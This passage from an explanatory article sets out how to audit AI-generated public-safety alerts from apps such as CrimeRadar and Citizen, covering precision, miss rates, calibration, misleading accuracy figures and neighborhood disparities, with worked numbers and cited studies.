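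The third test compares what the model finds with what it recommends. The developer asks the model in one prompt what the person in the report did and in another whether the app should warn people, then counts the cases where the model found no sign of danger but still recommended a warning. *FairLens* (2026), a fairness benchmark for models that interpret images, includes both kinds of question: whether a person appears to be committing a crime, and whether security staff would be likely to stop them.

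A mismatch can be correct, since the threshold rule can justify a warning about a fire that probably isn't real. But code can apply that rule, so the app doesn't need to request a recommendation from the model. The test would then catch any prompt that reintroduced that request.

### Deciding what counts as a true alert

These tests show whether the model treats similar cases alike, but it could be equally wrong about all of them. To measure errors, the developer needs a definition of a true alert and should write it down before looking at any results. The definition must cover both whether the alert matches its source and whether the event happened. A perfect summary of a hoax call matches its source, but the event did not happen. "Caller reports possible gunshots" is also accurate when the caller heard fireworks, but it should still count as a false alarm because people changed their plans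 over a shooting that did not happen.

The definition also needs limits on time, place and severity. For example, an alert might count as true only if it names the right kind of event and is off by no more than a quarter of a mile and half an hour. Otherwise, graders can accept an alert that puts a shooting on the wrong street as close enough.

An AI model can do much of the comparison between alerts and their sources, if people check its judgment first. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, used one to judge AI-written descriptions of police body-camera video. The rate at which systems reported events that the recording did not support ranged from 13.6% for the best system to 29.5% for the worst.

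To check this AI judge, two people labeled 100 events without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with their settled labels on 96. But the people found only 25 events unsupported, and the judge accepted one of those. That is an error rate of 4%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 19.5%. A developer who relies on an AI judge should therefore build a large collection of known false alerts to test it on.

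It is harder to establish whether the event happened, because official records also contain errors. In England and Wales, police recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2025, up from 80.5% in 2014, according to the police inspectorate's *How effectively do police record crime?*. Dispatchers' labels are even less reliable. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress but only 83% of others. An auditor should therefore use what officers or firefighters found at the scene wherever possible.

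Some alerts will remain unresolved, and the auditor should not quietly drop them. If 118 of 138 alerts prove true, 10 prove false and 10 stay unresolved, precision is between 86% and 93%, depending on how many of the unresolved alerts were true.

### How many alerts to check

An auditor can estimate precision from a random sample. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(precision × (1 − precision) ÷ number of alerts checked)

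If precision is 90%, checking 138 alerts gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. Narrowing it to two points takes about 864 alerts. These figures assume that the alerts are independent, so five alerts about the same fire should count as one.

The formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose an auditor checks 300 alerts and finds all of them true. If the real error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate of around 1% is therefore still plausible, which would mean about 100 false alerts a month for an app that sends 10,000.

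Severe claims need their own sample because they are rare and do the most harm when wrong. If 50 of those 10,000 alerts report shootings, a random sample of 138 will probably include one or none. The auditor should check all 50. Suppose only 30 of them prove true, compared with 92% of the other alerts. Overall precision would be 91.8%, and an auditor who looked only at that figure would miss that two in five shooting alerts were false.

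The same work can test calibration. Of 100 claims the system rated at about 67%, 67 should prove true, give or take nine. The sample has to include claims the system held back, because published alerts alone can't show whether a tenth of the claims it rated at 10% were true.

Companies can also make an error rate look tiny by choosing what to divide by. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight Digital Barriers* reports that a British police force's face-recognition system produced 61 alerts, 60 of them correct, for a precision of 98.4%. But the article also quotes an "overall accuracy" of 99.9997%, which presumably counts every passerby the system correctly ignored. Similarly, a safety app might process 10,000 radio clips and send 100 alerts, 10 of them false. If it missed no real incidents, it could advertise 99.9% accuracy even though one alert in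 ten was wrong.

### The sixty posts in Longmont

News stories aren't enough to calculate an error rate. For example, CrimeRadar falsely reported an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, but according to Firehouse, that was one of about 60 reports the app posted in the area that day, and several were accurate.

The article does not establish whether most of the 60 posts were accurate, so the one known false post does not imply an error rate of 1.7%. Precision was about 7% if the only accurate posts were the four or so that the article describes, and 98% if the apartment fire was the only mistake. The journalists were also writing about false alerts, so they had a reason to look at a day that had one, and another day might have had none or several. A list of CrimeRadar's posts also cannot show which emergencies it left out.

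The city does have an error rate for burglar alarms. City of Longmont's *False Alarm Fee* page defines a false alarm as one caused by human error or faulty equipment that requires a police response, with no evidence of a crime. Its *False Alarms / Security Companies* page reports that 98% of alarm-company calls are false. The definition may include a few alarms set off by burglars who fled without leaving a trace, but residents can see what the figure measures. It doesn't measure the error rate of CrimeRadar, whose alerts come from different events.

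Neither Citizen nor CrimeRadar appears to publish a comparable figure. STRV, Citizen's contractor, claims that the product's accuracy "hit human-level standards", but it gives no rate and does not specify which humans set the standard. CrimeRadar and Nextdoor gave no error rate in their statements to the Colorado reporters. San Jose's published figures for its gunshot sensors show that a city can require such numbers, at least for technology that its own police use.

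### Finding the events that the app missed

A system can achieve perfect precision by almost never sending an alert, so publishing precision alone can be misleading. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether short surveillance clips showed anything abnormal. With one simple prompt and one-second clips, every clip it flagged was abnormal, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the abnormal clips. With longer clips and a prompt that listed the kinds of events to look for, the model caught 53% of the abnormal clips, but its precision fell to 81%.

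To estimate misses, an auditor has to start from a list of real events and look for matching alerts. For fires, the list might come from fire department records of what crews found, and for gunfire, from police reports of casings, damage or injuries. The miss rate is the share of listed events that had no timely alert. A fire alert that arrives after the crew has left should count as a miss because it is too late to warn anyone.

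The auditor can then find out why the system missed each event. Perhaps nobody reported it, the police channel was encrypted, the software failed to recognize the call, or the system rated the claim too low to publish. A better model can't fix a lack of reports or an encrypted channel. The auditor can find claims that were rated too low by checking a sample of those the system held back.

Official lists leave out events that no one reported to the authorities. For lasting hazards such as fallen trees, auditors can estimate these missing events with Liu and colleagues' duplicate-report method, whose code is public. For gunfire, sensors can provide a partial second list. An auditor who can use neither should describe the result as the share of officially known events that the app missed.

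### Equal precision, unequal misses

Error rates for a whole city can hide large differences between neighborhoods, and equal precision does not rule those differences out. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 real emergencies, and the app sends at most one alert about each:

| | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 80 | 40 |
| Alerts that proved true | 72 | 36 |
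| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Real emergencies missed | 28 | 64 |

Alerts are equally reliable in both neighborhoods, but residents of the second get no warning of most emergencies. The cause could be fewer app users, encrypted radio or a model that gives less weight to reports from that area.

Gemini 1.0 showed a similar pattern in the doorbell study. When there was no crime, the model recommended calling the police at almost the same rate in majority-white and majority-minority neighborhoods, about 38% and 39% of the time. When there was a crime, it recommended calling them for 64.7% of videos from majority-white neighborhoods but only 51.8% from majority-minority ones. A bias test limited to false accusations would have missed this gap. Overall, Gemini tended to flag fewer videos from whiter areas, other things being equal, which is the opposite of the gap for actual crimes, so no single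 bias score could have described the model.

An app usually can't equalize every measure of error across areas at once. For example, one area might have emergencies on 100 of 1,000 evenings and another on 10. If the app catches 90% of emergencies in both areas with 90% precision, it sends 10 false alerts on the first area's 900 quiet evenings and one on the second area's 990. A quiet evening is therefore about 11 times as likely to bring a false alert in the first area, even though precision and the miss rate are the same in both. A company should publish precision and the miss rate for each area, because residents are likely to ask whether to believe an alert and whether they can infer anything from not getting one.

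Small numbers make these comparisons difficult. If the app catches eight of ten shootings in one neighborhood and six of ten in another, the difference could easily be due to chance. An auditor can group similar neighborhoods or combine several years of data. The auditor should also publish the number of events along with each percentage.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

Outside researchers can already do part of this testing by comparing a random sample of CrimeRadar's summaries with the original audio that TownTalk Labs provides, before the reports expire. Citizen's Incident Resolution feature could help show how many of the app's alerts proved true, if the company records outcomes for most incidents and not just the dramatic ones.

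A public feed is not enough for a full audit, because companies remove mistakes from it. After the apartment fire post disappeared from CrimeRadar, a sample of the remaining Longmont posts could not have included the one known error. The auditor needs every alert the app sent, including edited and deleted ones, with the exact notification text, the times and the number of phones that received each alert.

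The auditor also needs the original post or audio for each alert, the claims the system held back, and the probability the system estimated for each claim. The company should supply the model version, prompts and thresholds in use at the time, since an error rate from March may not apply to a model installed in April. Locations must be precise enough to compare neighborhoods. Much of this material contains names and addresses, so the auditor could work with it on the company's premises and publish only totals.

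The auditor should choose the sample, because a company that picks its own can leave out the worst days. The results should also reach people harmed by an alert. Mustafa and Husain list what someone would need to contest an AI-generated claim in a police record: the knowledge that AI produced it, the part of the recording it relies on, the model version and output log, and the error rates for similar recordings. A man linked to a crime by an app would need the same information to show that the accusation came from the software and not from a witness.
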